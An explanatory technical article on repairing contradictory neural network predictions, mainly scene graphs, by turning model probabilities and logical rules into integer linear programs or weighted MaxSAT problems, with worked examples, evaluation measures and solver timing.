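# Enforcing logical consistency on neural network predictions by constraint optimisation

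## Why do a neural network's predictions contradict one another?

A neural network that analyses an image, a video or a text usually makes many predictions at once, and these often contradict one another. Constraint optimisation can remove the contradictions without changing the network, which is called the base model. A solver, a program that searches for the best combination of values under stated conditions, takes the probabilities that the base model has computed and finds the most probable set of predictions that satisfies a list of rules.

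Scene graphs are a convenient case because nearly every statement in one bears on another. A scene graph describes an image as objects with attributes, joined by labelled relations. *Image Retrieval using Scene Graphs*, by Johnson, Krishna and colleagues, introduced the idea in 2015 to let people search for pictures by what goes on in them. In one of its graphs, a girl has the attribute "blonde", a relation "holding" runs from the girl to a racket, and a relation "behind" runs from a fence to the girl. Each relation is a directed triple of subject, predicate and object, so "fence behind girl" is a different triple from "girl behind fence".

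### From an image to a graph

Johnson and colleagues paid people to write their scene graphs. Two years later, *Scene Graph Generation by Iterative Message Passing* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) presented a network trained to produce them from images. The network has to choose a class for every candidate object and a predicate for every ordered pair of objects, with "none" among the options.

*Consistent Scene Graph Generation by Constraint Optimization* (Chen, Marussy et al., 2022) divides this work among separately trained networks. An object detector marks which pixels belong to each object. An attribute network takes the image and one object's pixels and returns a probability for every possible value of each attribute. The probabilities for each attribute add up to 1, such as 0.9 for metal and 0.1 for rubber. A relation network takes the features of two objects, joined end to end, and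 returns the probability that each type of relation holds from the first object to the second. One of the paper's two main test sets is Blocksworld, which contains computer-drawn cubes, spheres and cylinders stacked in towers. Its possible relations are left, right, above and below.

The result is a graph of probabilities, but most uses need a definite graph. The simplest way to get one is to take the most probable value of each item separately, which gives the unconstrained prediction. Current systems often do much the same. *Visual Commonsense Driven Knowledge Refinements for Scene Graph Generation* (Neau, Baloch and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which keeps the top predicate for every ordered pair of objects, multiplies its score by the scores of the two object labels, and retains the triples with the highest products.

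### How separate choices collide

Suppose that two mugs, A and B, stand almost one behind the other. For the pair (A, B), the base model gives "left of" a probability of 0.55 and "right of" 0.45. For (B, A), it gives "left of" 0.52 and "right of" 0.48. Both estimates are reasonable because the mugs are almost aligned, but choosing the more likely relation for each pair produces a contradiction: "A is left of B" and "B is left of A". If the probabilities are multiplied as if the two predictions were independent, this impossible combination also scores highest, at 0.55 × 0.52 = 0.286, compared with 0.264 and 0.234 for the two possible arrangements.

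The relation network processes the pair (A, B) separately from (B, A), with the features of the first object placed first in the input, and nothing makes its two answers agree. Chen and colleagues give an example involving two kinds of relation. From a green cylinder to a red cube, "left" scores highest at 0.6, followed by "above" at 0.4; from the cube to the cylinder, "below" scores highest at 0.7. Choosing the highest score in each direction puts the cylinder to the left of the cube and the cube below the cylinder, but "left" requires "right" in the other direction, and "below" requires "above".

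Training does little to prevent this. The usual training penalty, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, added up over all objects and relations. Suhail, Mittal and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Learning for Scene Graph Generation*, wrote out the assumption behind the sum:

log p(graph | image) = Σ log p(object | image) + Σ log p(relation | image)

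No term in the training loss depends on two labels jointly. In an example from Suhail and colleagues, a man stands on a rock with a surfboard, and a trained model predicted "man riding wave". The loss treats that error the same as "man behind wave", which is also wrong but possible for someone on a rock. The network of Xu and colleagues passes information between objects and relations before predicting labels, which improved its relation predictions. Suhail and colleagues object that such exchanges supply context on the input side but do not constrain the combination of labels in the output.

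The training data could in principle teach the rules anyway, but they are sparse. The 150 object classes and 50 predicates that Xu and colleagues used allow 150 × 150 × 50 = 1,125,000 possible triples. Neau and colleagues put the number of distinct triples in the leading datasets at a few tens of thousands, each with a handful of examples. A regularity such as "a vehicle has one driver" appears in such data only as a weak pattern spread over many separate pairs.

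The output layer can also allow contradictions. A softmax layer makes the probabilities of the candidate labels sum to 1, so one label can gain only if others lose. A sigmoid layer scores each label separately, which suits cases where several can be true (a person may be touching a cup and holding it), but it also lets "sitting on" and "standing on" both score high for the same person and chair. In *Coupled Scene Graph Anticipation*, Zeno, Sisodia and colleagues (2026) tested for such contradictions in SceneSayerODE, a model that forecasts the relations in coming video frames. For each pair of objects and each group of related predicates, they checked whether the two top-ranked predicates excluded each other, and found that they did in 54.40% of cases. That probably overstates the problem, because the measure uses only ranks and the second predicate may have had a very low score. The models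 were also trained for only four passes over 600 videos.

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, contradict themselves too. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) asked ten open models whether X was to the left or right of Y, then swapped X and Y and asked again. On photographs, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.85% of single questions correctly, but got both questions in a pair right only 81.03% of the time. In roughly 16% of pairs, therefore, one answer was right and the other wrong, and because only two answers were possible, the model had contradicted itself. Several of the text-only language models that some of these systems are built on nearly always answered "left" or "above" whatever the description contained, so they scored 50% on single questions and 0% on pairs. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) similarly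 reports that models trained to follow instructions rarely changed a true-or-false verdict when "right" replaced "left" in the statement.

Stronger models contradict themselves less often, but the problem remains. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking in Space*, had models explore real indoor scenes view by view and then answer linked questions. Some questions asked for two distances and a comparison between them. The proprietary models, from the Claude 5.5 and GPT-6 families, gave comparisons that contradicted their own estimates in at most 2.9% of cases. Other questions came in mirrored pairs, such as where an object lies for someone at the stool facing the washing machine, and for someone at the washing machine facing the stool. The same models' answers to these pairs contradicted each other in 10 to 37% of cases, and in 2 to 26% even when the models were given the ideal route. The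 rates are rough because there were only 53 such pairs.

### Rules, hard and soft

A constraint, or rule, is a logical statement that an acceptable set of predictions must satisfy. The rules people write for scene graphs differ in what makes them true, which affects how strictly a solver should enforce them.

Type rules limit what may stand at either end of a relation. Only a person can wear a hat, or in logical notation:

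∀x, y: Wears(x, y) ∧ Hat(y) ⇒ Person(x)

The sign ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". Such rules apply to text as well as images. *DomiKnowS* (2021) describes a software library for combining such knowledge with neural networks, and gives the example that the relation "work for" holds only between people and organisations.

Relation rules link one relation to another through the meaning of the words. Left is the inverse of right:

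∀x, y: Left(x, y) ⇔ Right(y, x)

The double arrow means that each side implies the other. This rule holds for every photograph, provided that both relations refer to the same viewpoint.

Norms are rules about how things ought to be, for example that vehicles keep to their lane. Chen and colleagues expect experts to derive such rules from traffic law and safety regulations. For Blocksworld they invented norms instead, including a ban on placing a large object on a small one. Norms can be violated, and a driving system needs to detect when a car has swerved out of its lane. A solver that enforced lane-keeping without exception would remove the swerve from the graph.

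Constraints are therefore divided into hard constraints, which no accepted prediction may break, and soft constraints, which a prediction may break for a stated penalty. The inverse rule for left and right can safely be hard. Many type rules that look equally safe have exceptions. Donadello and Serafini (2019), in *Compensating Supervision Incompleteness with Prior Knowledge in Semantic Image Interpretation*, point out that a circus dog on a horse would falsify the rule that dogs do not ride. As a soft constraint, the rule would still discourage most false reports of riding dogs, but strong evidence from the image could outweigh the penalty. Chen and colleagues make all their rules hard, including the invented norms. This is harmless in their main experiments because they tested on scenes that obey every rule.

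### Consistent and wrong

A set of predictions is consistent if it satisfies every stated constraint, even if the predictions are false. For example, if an image shows a cube to the left of a ball, and the only constraint is that "left of" is the inverse of "right of", then a graph with "ball left of cube" and "cube right of ball" is consistent even though both predictions are wrong.

If the real scene obeys the rules, a completely correct graph does too, so any violation means that at least one prediction is wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore call inconsistency a symptom of error. However, errors that are consistent with one another break no rules, and a violation does not show which of the conflicting predictions is wrong.

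Different measures are therefore needed for truth and for consistency. Relation recall is the share of true relations that the prediction contains:

relation recall = (true triples that appear in the prediction) ÷ (all true triples)

Researchers favour recall because people who label photographs leave most relations out. In the dataset of Xu and colleagues, only 1.6% of object pairs carry a label, so a predicted relation that is missing from the labels may well be correct. Scene accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share of predicted scene graphs that match the true graph completely. The consistency rate is the share of predicted graphs that satisfy every constraint, whether or not they match the true graph. Chen and colleagues proposed these two whole-scene measures because safety-critical uses require knowing whether all of a given scene's predictions can be trusted. High recall is a poor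 guide to this. Ten objects form 90 ordered pairs, and if each relation had an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole graph would be right only about 40% of the time.

For the cube and the ball, the measures come apart as follows.

| Predicted relations | Relation recall | Matches the scene | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube left of ball, ball right of cube | 2/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Cube left of ball, ball left of cube | 1/2 | No | No |
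| Cube right of ball, ball left of cube | 0/2 | No | Yes |

Moving from the second row to the third makes the graph consistent and loses the one relation that was correct.

Chen and colleagues work through a slightly larger case, with three objects, one relation for each of the six ordered pairs, and four attributes per object. The predicted graph gives the red object the wrong shape and gets one relation wrong. Strict relation recall (SGGen in the literature) counts a triple as correct only if the predicate is right and both objects have the right attributes and location. The red object appears in four of the six relations, so its wrong shape makes all four count as wrong, and the score is 2/6. The wrong relation must be one of those four, or the score would be lower. A lenient version, SGGen+, matches the objects in a relation by location alone and counts attributes as separate items. With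 6 relations and 12 attributes, two of them wrong, the score is 16/18. Scene accuracy is 0, because the graph does not match the true one. Consistency is also 0, because the wrong relation and its unchanged counterpart in the opposite direction break the inverse rule.

The same graph therefore scores 33%, 89% or nothing. Some versions of recall also cannot detect contradictions because of how they are defined. Zeno and colleagues examined a common scoring procedure that keeps only the highest-scoring predicate from each group for every pair of objects. If "sitting on" scores 0.9 and "standing on" scores 0.8, the procedure discards "standing on" before it computes recall. They proved that the score for "standing on" can take any value below the score for "sitting on" without changing recall.

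### Repairing the output

Chen and colleagues leave the base model unchanged and replace an inconsistent prediction with the most probable consistent one. For the cylinder and the cube, the pair "above" (0.4) and "below" (0.7) is more probable than the pair "left" (0.6) and "right" (0.1). The solver therefore labels the cylinder as above the cube, even though "left" was the most probable single label for the cylinder's position. Because the rules sit outside the network, adding a new one requires no retraining. But the solver has no access to the image, so its only information about a particular scene is the base model's probabilities.

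## How are probabilities and rules turned into an optimisation problem?

The method was first applied to text, about ten years before scene graphs. In *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks*, Roth and Yih (2004) labelled the people, places and organisations in news sentences together with the relations between them. They trained one classifier for the entities and another for the relations, and neither received the other's output. Their rules stated which types of entity each relation can join. "Work for" links a person to an organisation, "live in" links a person to a place, and "kill" links one person to another. The label "none", for pairs without any of the listed relations, is allowed between any two entities.

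### One sentence as a linear program

*Global Inference for Entity and Relation Identification via a Linear Programming Formulation* (Roth and Yih, 2007), a longer account, gives the actual probabilities for a sentence reporting that Milan Ernjakovic, a candidate of the Serb Democratic Party, became a deputy speaker. For Ernjakovic, the entity classifier gave "place" a probability of 0.36 and "person" 0.31. For the party, it gave "person" 0.41 and "organisation" 0.40. For the relation from Ernjakovic to the party, the relation classifier gave "work for" 0.44 and "none" 0.26. Choosing the most probable label for each item would label Ernjakovic a "place", the party a "person", and the relation "work for", meaning that a place works for a person.

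Roth and Yih gave every label a cost of −log p, where p is its probability, so more probable labels have lower costs. (All logarithms here are natural.) Breaking a rule adds an infinite cost, or in practice a very large one. The best labelling is the one with the lowest total cost. The costs for these three items alone are as follows.

| Labelling | Ernjakovic | Party | Relation | Cost of labels | Obeys the rules |
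|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained prediction | place | person | work for | 2.73 | No |
| Cheapest that obeys the rules | person | organisation | work for | 2.91 | Yes |
| Cheapest without a relation | place | person | none | 3.26 | Yes |

Changing both entities is cheaper than dropping the relation, and in this case the new labels are the correct ones.

Roth and Yih wrote the problem as an integer linear program (ILP) so that they could give it to a solver. An ILP optimises a linear score over whole-number variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Each possible label of each item has a variable that equals 1 if the solver chooses that label and 0 otherwise. The variables for one item must add up to 1, so each item gets exactly one label. The score to minimise is a weighted sum of all the variables.

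The rules need an extra step because a violation depends on two labels at once. Penalising it directly would mean multiplying two variables, which a linear score does not allow. Roth and Yih therefore added a variable for each pairing of a relation label with an entity label, such as "work for" with a place as its first argument. Linear equations make this variable equal 1 exactly when the solver chooses both labels, and the score multiplies it by the infinite penalty.

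The full sentence contains eight entities, which form 56 ordered pairs. With four possible labels for each entity and six for each pair, there are about 10⁴⁸ ways to label the sentence. The solver corrected the labels of both entities above and removed several false "work for" relations, including one from a place to the party. It kept another false one, from Ernjakovic to the Serb Radical Party, because a person and an organisation satisfy the rule.

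Roth and Yih tested the method on 1,437 sentences. Without the solver, 5% to 25% of the correctly labelled relations had at least one wrongly labelled entity. With the solver, none did, because each relation allows only one type of entity at each end. The rules improved results for the "work for" relation mainly by removing false relations, which raised precision (the share of predicted relations that are right) from 51.6% to 72.9%, while recall fell from 42.1% to 40.4%.

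They also showed that a user can add a rule after training. For sentences known to report a killing, they required at least one pair of entities to have the relation "kill". This rule is a single inequality requiring the "kill" variables to add up to 1 or more. It raised the F1 score for that relation, which combines precision and recall, from 81.7% to 86.2% without retraining.

*The Integer Linear Programming Inference Cookbook* (Srikumar and Roth, 2023) traces the use of ILP in language processing to this work and to machine translation research from the same year. ILP later spread to parsing, summarisation and many other tasks. *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) calls the approach constrained inference, as opposed to training a model with a penalty for violations. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) still describes an ILP on top of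 a network's scores as the simple way to enforce rules that are hard to build into training.

### The probability of a whole graph

Chen and colleagues set up a similar optimisation for scene graphs, but their rules can be any statements in first-order logic, which can express "for all" and "there exists". Ideally, the solver would find the rule-abiding graph most likely to match the true scene. That probability is unknown for a new image, so they approximate it from the base model's output.

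That output is a probabilistic graph, with a probability for every possible relation and every possible attribute value. Each relation is scored separately, with probability p of holding and 1 − p of not holding, so the probabilities for one pair of objects need not add up to 1, unlike those for the values of an attribute. The list of objects is fixed, so the solver can change an object's colour or position but cannot add an object that the detector missed.

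Each possible relation and each possible attribute value becomes a true/false variable. Ten Blocksworld objects form 90 ordered pairs, and each pair has four relation variables, for a total of 360. These alone allow 2³⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁸, different graphs.

To compare graphs, the solver needs a single probability for each. Chen and colleagues obtain it by assuming that all the base model's predictions are independent, which makes the probability of a graph a product:

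P(graph | image) = Π p(relations in the graph) × Π (1 − p)(relations not in the graph) × Π p(chosen attribute values)

The sign Π means that all terms of that kind are multiplied together. The product also includes a factor for each relation that is left out, so leaving out a relation with a probability of 0.9 multiplies the total by only 0.1.

The independence assumption is compatible with rules that tie the predictions together, because the product combines the base model's evidence about the separate items and the rules then exclude impossible combinations. The base model supplies no joint probabilities to use instead, and calculations with joint probabilities are intractable in general.

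The independence assumption can still cause errors where items depend on each other in ways that no rule expresses. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) point out that it fits best when the image fully determines the scene. The true distribution then puts all its probability on one graph, which a product can represent exactly. The assumption fits badly when something blocks part of the view. Suppose a screen hides a cube and a ball, and the image does not show which is on the left. Each hidden object has an even chance of being the cube, so the product gives a probability of 0.25 to each of four combinations, including the impossible ones with two cubes or two balls. A rule that exactly one of the objects is a cube would exclude these. Without that rule, the solver scores two cubes as highly as a cube and a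 ball.

Multiplying probabilities can also give the wrong answer when several predictions share an error. In Blocksworld, all the blocks in a tower must lie on the same side of any object next to it. Suppose object A stands beside a tower of four blocks, and the base model gives "A is left of the block" a probability of 0.6 for three of them and 0.25 for the fourth. If "right" is the only alternative, the product is higher for left (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.054) than for right (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.048). But the relation network uses the same features of A in all four predictions. If one blurred edge of A produced all three scores of 0.6, they are a single piece of evidence. Counting it once reverses the result, giving 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 for left and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 for right.

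Researchers also disagree about whether the independence assumption harms training. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) proved that it can push networks that learn from logical rules towards overconfident predictions. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) objects that their conclusions depend on a non-standard training loss that omits negative examples. Van Krieken and colleagues (2025) reply that the test problem behind this objection lacked the ambiguity that causes the overconfidence. The dispute is about networks that must infer intermediate labels from rules. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on labelled attributes and relations and applied the rules afterwards, so the blocked view and the shared error matter more for their method than this dispute does.

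### From a product to a sum

Solvers for this kind of problem handle weighted sums, so Chen and colleagues take the logarithm of the product:

log P(graph | image) = Σ log p(relations in the graph) + Σ log (1 − p)(relations not in the graph) + Σ log p(chosen attribute values)

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the graph with the highest sum of log probabilities also has the highest product of probabilities. Chen and colleagues maximise the sum of log p, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log p, as Roth and Yih did.

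### Writing the rules as clauses

The solver also needs the rules in a standard form, as a list of clauses. A clause is one or more variables, each possibly negated, joined by "or". The rule "if a, then b" becomes the clause ¬a ∨ b ("not a, or b"), because the rule is broken only when a is true and b is false.

Rules in first-order logic refer to objects in general, whereas the variables refer to particular objects in one image. Grounding bridges the gap by writing a rule out once for every combination of objects it applies to. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the rule that if x is to the right of y, then y is to the left of x and not to its right. For two objects, o1 and o2, the rule yields three different clauses:

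- ¬right(o1, o2) ∨ left(o2, o1)
- ¬right(o2, o1) ∨ left(o1, o2)
- ¬right(o1, o2) ∨ ¬right(o2, o1)

"There exists" turns into a longer clause. One of the invented norms for Blocksworld is that every large cube must have something on top of it. In a scene with objects a, b and c, grounding the norm for a gives:

¬large(a) ∨ ¬cube(a) ∨ above(b, a) ∨ above(c, a)

The grounded rule holds if a is not large, a is not a cube, or b or c is above a. Grounding is possible because the detector has already returned a finite list of objects, and a program has to repeat it for every image. In a scene of ten objects, a rule about two different objects produces 90 versions and a rule about three produces 720. The number of versions affects how long the solver takes.

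Further clauses keep the answer well formed by requiring each object to have exactly one value for each attribute. For material, the clause metal(a) ∨ rubber(a) requires at least one of the two, and ¬metal(a) ∨ ¬rubber(a) forbids both. Chen and colleagues also give the absence of a relation its own variable, and require exactly one of "left" and "not left" to be true for each ordered pair of objects.

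The "exactly one" clauses are essential because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so making a variable true either lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. Without these clauses, the solver could reach the maximum score of zero by making every variable false, which would give an empty answer.

The result is a weighted MaxSAT problem, where the goal is to find true/false values that satisfy all the hard clauses and maximise the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses. The grounded rules and the "exactly one" clauses are hard. Each soft clause is a single variable, such as left(o1, o2), weighted by the logarithm of the corresponding probability.

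The same format can accommodate soft rules. Suppose each breach of "dogs do not ride" lowers the score by 3. A graph with one riding dog is then selected only if it is more than e³ (about 20) times as probable as the best graph without one. Roth and Yih also noted that their constraints could carry finite weights. Someone must then choose the weights or estimate them from data.

### From clauses to inequalities

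Chen and colleagues translate the MaxSAT problem into an ILP and pass it to Gurobi, a commercial solver. "True" becomes 1 and "false" becomes 0. Srikumar and Roth give a recipe for each logical form:

| Logical form | Linear form |
|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a in place of a |
| a or b | a + b ≥ 1 |
| exactly one of a, b and c | a + b + c = 1 |
| if a, then b | b − a ≥ 0 |
| a exactly when b | a − b = 0 |

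Take the physical rule that nothing can rest on a sphere. For two objects x and y, the clause is ¬sphere(x) ∨ ¬above(y, x). Replacing each negated variable gives (1 − sphere(x)) + (1 − above(y, x)) ≥ 1, which simplifies to sphere(x) + above(y, x) ≤ 1. The variables cannot both be 1, as the rule demands. The clause about large cubes becomes

above(b, a) + above(c, a) ≥ large(a) + cube(a) − 1

If a is large and a cube, the right-hand side is 1 and something must be above a. Otherwise the right-hand side is 0 or less, and the inequality has no effect.

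Any statement built from "and", "or" and "not" can be translated exactly into a set of linear inequalities. The same rule can have several correct translations, and Srikumar and Roth found that solvers generally work faster with fewer inequalities. For example, it is better to write "a exactly when b" as one equation than as two implications.

### A repair worked in full

The green cylinder and the red cube from the previous section are small enough to solve by hand. In the example by Chen and colleagues, the cylinder is o1, the cube is o2, and all the attributes are certain. The base model gives these probabilities:

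| Relation | From cylinder to cube | From cube to cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| right | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| above | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| below | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Only two of the eight probabilities exceed 0.5. The unconstrained graph therefore contains left(o1, o2) and below(o2, o1). Its probability includes the six absent relations:

(0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7) × (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.080

The inverse rules for left/right and above/below group the eight variables into four pairs, and the two variables in each pair must have the same truth value. No rule connects different pairs, so optimising each pair separately gives the best graph.

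| Cylinder to cube, with cube to cylinder | Both hold | Neither holds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, with right | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | neither |
| right, with left | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | neither |
| above, with below | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | both |
| below, with above | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | neither |

The best consistent graph puts the cylinder above the cube and the cube below the cylinder. Its probability is 0.36 × 0.72 × 0.28 × 0.49 ≈ 0.036.

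If the two relations in one of the table's pairs have probabilities p and q, "both" scores higher than "neither" when pq > (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to p + q > 1. For "above" and "below" the sum is 1.1, so the solver keeps both. For "left" and "right" it is 0.7, so the solver rejects both, even though "left" has a probability of 0.6.

These rules allow the objects to be unrelated. If "below" had scored 0.55 instead of 0.7, the sum would have been 0.95, and the best consistent graph would have contained no relation between the cylinder and the cube. Adding a rule that exactly one of the four relations holds in each direction would prevent this, but it would not change the answer for the original score of 0.7.

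A solver receives the same problem as an ILP. Since a relation is either present or absent, its two logarithms can merge into one weight, log(p / (1 − p)), which is positive when p is above 0.5. The solver then has to maximise

0.405 left(o1, o2) − 2.197 right(o1, o2) − 0.405 above(o1, o2) − 0.847 below(o1, o2) − 1.386 left(o2, o1) − 2.197 right(o2, o1) − 0.847 above(o2, o1) + 0.847 below(o2, o1)

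under four equations:

- left(o1, o2) = right(o2, o1)
- right(o1, o2) = left(o2, o1)
- above(o1, o2) = below(o2, o1)
- below(o1, o2) = above(o2, o1)

Without the equations, the best total is 0.405 + 0.847 = 1.252. With them, it is −0.405 + 0.847 = 0.442.

The weights in this example differ from those in Example 5 of the paper by Chen and colleagues, which gives the raw probabilities (0.4 for "above" and 0.7 for "below") where the paper's formula requires logarithms. The hard clause in Example 5 also relates "above" and "below" in the same direction, although the rule links opposite directions.

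Adding raw probabilities or adding their logarithms gives the same result for these two blocks, but the results can differ in other cases. Suppose that two objects must have the same colour. The first is red with a probability of 0.68, blue with 0.30 and green with 0.02. The second is red with 0.05, blue with 0.38 and green with 0.57. Adding raw probabilities favours red, with 0.73 against 0.68 for blue. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.034 for red and 0.114 for blue, so blue is over three times as probable. The raw sum gives too little weight to the low probability that the second object is red.

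### Why the answer is the most probable explanation

In probabilistic reasoning, the most probable explanation is the most likely complete set of facts that agrees with some evidence. For example, if the evidence is a patient's symptoms, the explanation states which diseases the patient has and which they don't. In *Using Weighted MAX-SAT Engines to Solve MPE*, Park (2002) showed how to convert the problem of finding this explanation into weighted MaxSAT. He found that search methods designed for MaxSAT often produced far better solutions than earlier local search methods for the original problem. Chen and colleagues use this conversion.

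For scene graphs, the "evidence" is the statement that the scene obeys the rules. In the medical case, the probabilities stay fixed and the evidence changes from patient to patient. Here the evidence stays fixed, and the base model supplies new probabilities for each image. For any graph that obeys the rules,

P(graph | image, rules hold) = P(graph | image) ÷ P(rules hold | image)

The divisor is the same for every graph, so the solver can leave it out and look for the consistent graph with the highest original probability.

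Calculating the divisor for the cylinder and the cube shows how likely the repaired graph is to be correct. Adding the probabilities of "both" and "neither" for each pair and multiplying the four sums gives 0.42 × 0.74 × 0.46 × 0.58 ≈ 0.083. Under the independence assumption, the base model therefore assigns about 92% of the probability to graphs that break a rule. Given that the rules hold, the repaired graph has a probability of 0.036 ÷ 0.083, or about 0.43, and the runner-up, the graph with no relations, has about 0.28. The most probable explanation is thus more likely to be wrong than right here, even if the base model's probabilities are accurate and independent. The solver returns only the winning graph, so a user who wants its probability has to compute it separately.

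### The cost of repair

The cost of repair measures how far the solver had to depart from the base model's preferred graph:

cost of repair = log [P(unconstrained graph) ÷ P(repaired graph)]

For the two blocks, removing "left" divides the probability by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and adding "above" divides it by another 1.5, so the ratio is 2.25. In logarithms, each change adds 0.405 to the cost, for a total of about 0.81.

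The cost is never negative, because no graph is more probable than the unconstrained one. If that graph already obeys the rules, the cost is zero and the solver returns it unchanged, unless another valid graph is equally probable, in which case it could return that one instead. Chen and colleagues call the method "hippocratic", after the medical principle of doing no harm, because it leaves valid graphs alone.

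A low cost means that the base model gave the two graphs nearly equal probabilities. For the two mugs that stood almost one behind the other, the ratio is 0.286 ÷ 0.264 and the cost is 0.08. For Ernjakovic and his party, taken on their own, the cost is 0.17. The cost depends entirely on the base model's probabilities, so a low-cost repair may still produce a false graph.

When several predictions together break a rule, the solver changes the one with the smallest penalty for being changed. For example, one Blocksworld rule forbids placing a large object on a small one. If the base model gives a probability of 0.8 to one block being above another, 0.9 to the lower block being small, and 0.6 to the upper block being large, its predictions break this rule. The penalty is log(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 2.20 for making the lower block large, and at least log(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39 for removing the relation. It is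 only log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41 for making the upper block small, so the solver makes that change. If somebody really has put a large block on a small one, the repaired graph will describe the large block as small.

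## How long does solving take, and what if there is no solution?

The cylinder and the cube were easy to solve by hand because their eight variables fell into four separate pairs. In larger scenes, the rules link most of the variables to one another and there are too many combinations to try one by one, so a solver has to rule out large groups at once.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound, the standard method for solving an ILP, first lets each variable take any value from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 or 1, which makes the problem much easier. This relaxed problem allows every solution of the original, so its best score is an upper bound on the original's best score. If its best solution consists of whole numbers, it solves the original too. If not, the solver picks a variable with a fractional value and splits the problem in two, fixing the variable at 0 in one branch and at 1 in the other.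 It repeats the process on each branch, discarding any branch whose upper bound is no better than the best whole-number solution found so far.

Suppose the base model gives three people, a, b and c, probabilities of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7 of driving the same car, and a rule allows only one driver. The weights log(p / (1 − p)) are 1.386, 1.099 and 0.847. Grounding the rule for each pair of people gives a + b ≤ 1, a + c ≤ 1 and b + c ≤ 1. The best relaxed solution sets a, b and c to 0.5 each, for a total weight of 1.666. The solver then branches on a. With a = 1, the other two must be 0, and the total is 1.386. With a = 0, the total cannot exceed 1.099, so the solver discards that branch and returns a as the driver.

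The single inequality a + b + c ≤ 1 expresses the same rule and excludes the three half-drivers, so the first relaxed solution is already correct. Modern solvers search for such stronger inequalities automatically, which greatly reduces the branching.

In the worst case, though, the number of branches can double with every added variable. Integer linear programming is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a method that solves every integer linear program quickly, and most researchers believe none exists. In practice, the solving time depends on how hard the problems from real images are.

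### Larger scenes, many more constraints

The size of the problem depends mainly on grounding. A rule about three different objects, such as "if x is left of y and y is left of z, then x is left of z", has n(n − 1)(n − 2) versions in a scene of n objects.

| Objects in the scene | Versions of a two-object rule | Versions of a three-object rule | Versions of a four-object rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
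| 10 | 90 | 720 | 5,040 |
| 19 | 342 | 5,814 | 93,024 |

Chen and colleagues timed their method on Blocksworld and CLEVR scenes of 3 to 19 objects. CLEVR is similar to Blocksworld, but its objects stand on a flat surface instead of in towers. They stopped at 19 because a typical image in a large dataset of real photographs contains about that many objects. For each scene size, they averaged ten measurements of the time needed to create the optimisation problem, solve it and turn the solution back into a graph.

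The largest scenes produced tens of thousands of grounded constraints. The axes of the results charts end at 40,000 constraints and 2.5 seconds, so even these scenes took only seconds. The total time grew almost in proportion to the number of constraints, far more slowly than the worst case for an NP-hard problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that most of the constraints are easy to satisfy and that the base model's probabilities guide the solver towards the answer. The time to create the problem rose steadily with the number of objects, but the time to solve it fluctuated, perhaps because some predictions were better than others. If so, a poor base model also makes the solver slower.

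In the main experiments, with 3 to 10 objects per scene, an ordinary personal computer repaired more than 30 scenes a second. That rate does not hold for crowded scenes. A three-object rule has 120 versions for six objects and nearly 50 times as many for 19. Nineteen is only an average, and a photograph with 30 objects would need 24,360 versions.

### A few very slow images

Neau and colleagues timed a similar repair step on real photographs, using 32,665 rules they had extracted from training data. They used an answer set solver, which takes rules written in a logical programming language and finds the highest-scoring set of facts that satisfies them. The times per image, in milliseconds, were as follows.

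| | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving | 84.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Total, including grounding | 96.8 | 9.8 | 27.0 |

Half of the images took less than 10 milliseconds, but the mean is 96.8 milliseconds. The fastest 95% took at most 27 milliseconds each, so they contribute at most 25.7 milliseconds to the mean. The slowest 5% contribute at least the remaining 71.1, so they took at least 1.4 seconds each on average, which is longer than the "up to a second" that Neau and colleagues give for complex images.

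The gap arises because their program works in two stages. The first stage treats each pair of objects separately and picks the highest-scoring predicate that the objects' positions allow, without searching through combinations. The second stage runs only if these choices conflict across pairs, as in one photograph where the base model predicted that eight people were driving the same train. The solver then has to choose predicates for several pairs jointly, and a few such images take up nearly all the solving time.

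Neau and colleagues consider the process fast enough for real-time use, especially if a computer works on several images in parallel. Parallel work increases the number of images processed per second but does not shorten the wait for each one. For a system with a deadline, the slowest images matter more than the mean or the median. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame. About 95% of these photographs would meet that deadline, but in a video the hard frames would often follow one another, because consecutive frames look alike. Two seconds of a difficult scene would contain 60 frames, which would take 84 seconds to compute at 1.4 seconds each.

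### Settling for a good answer

A time limit is one way to meet a deadline. During branch and bound, the solver keeps the best whole-number solution it has found and an upper bound on the score of any other. That solution satisfies every hard constraint, so stopping early still gives a consistent answer as long as the solver has found a solution by then. The answer may not be the most probable one.

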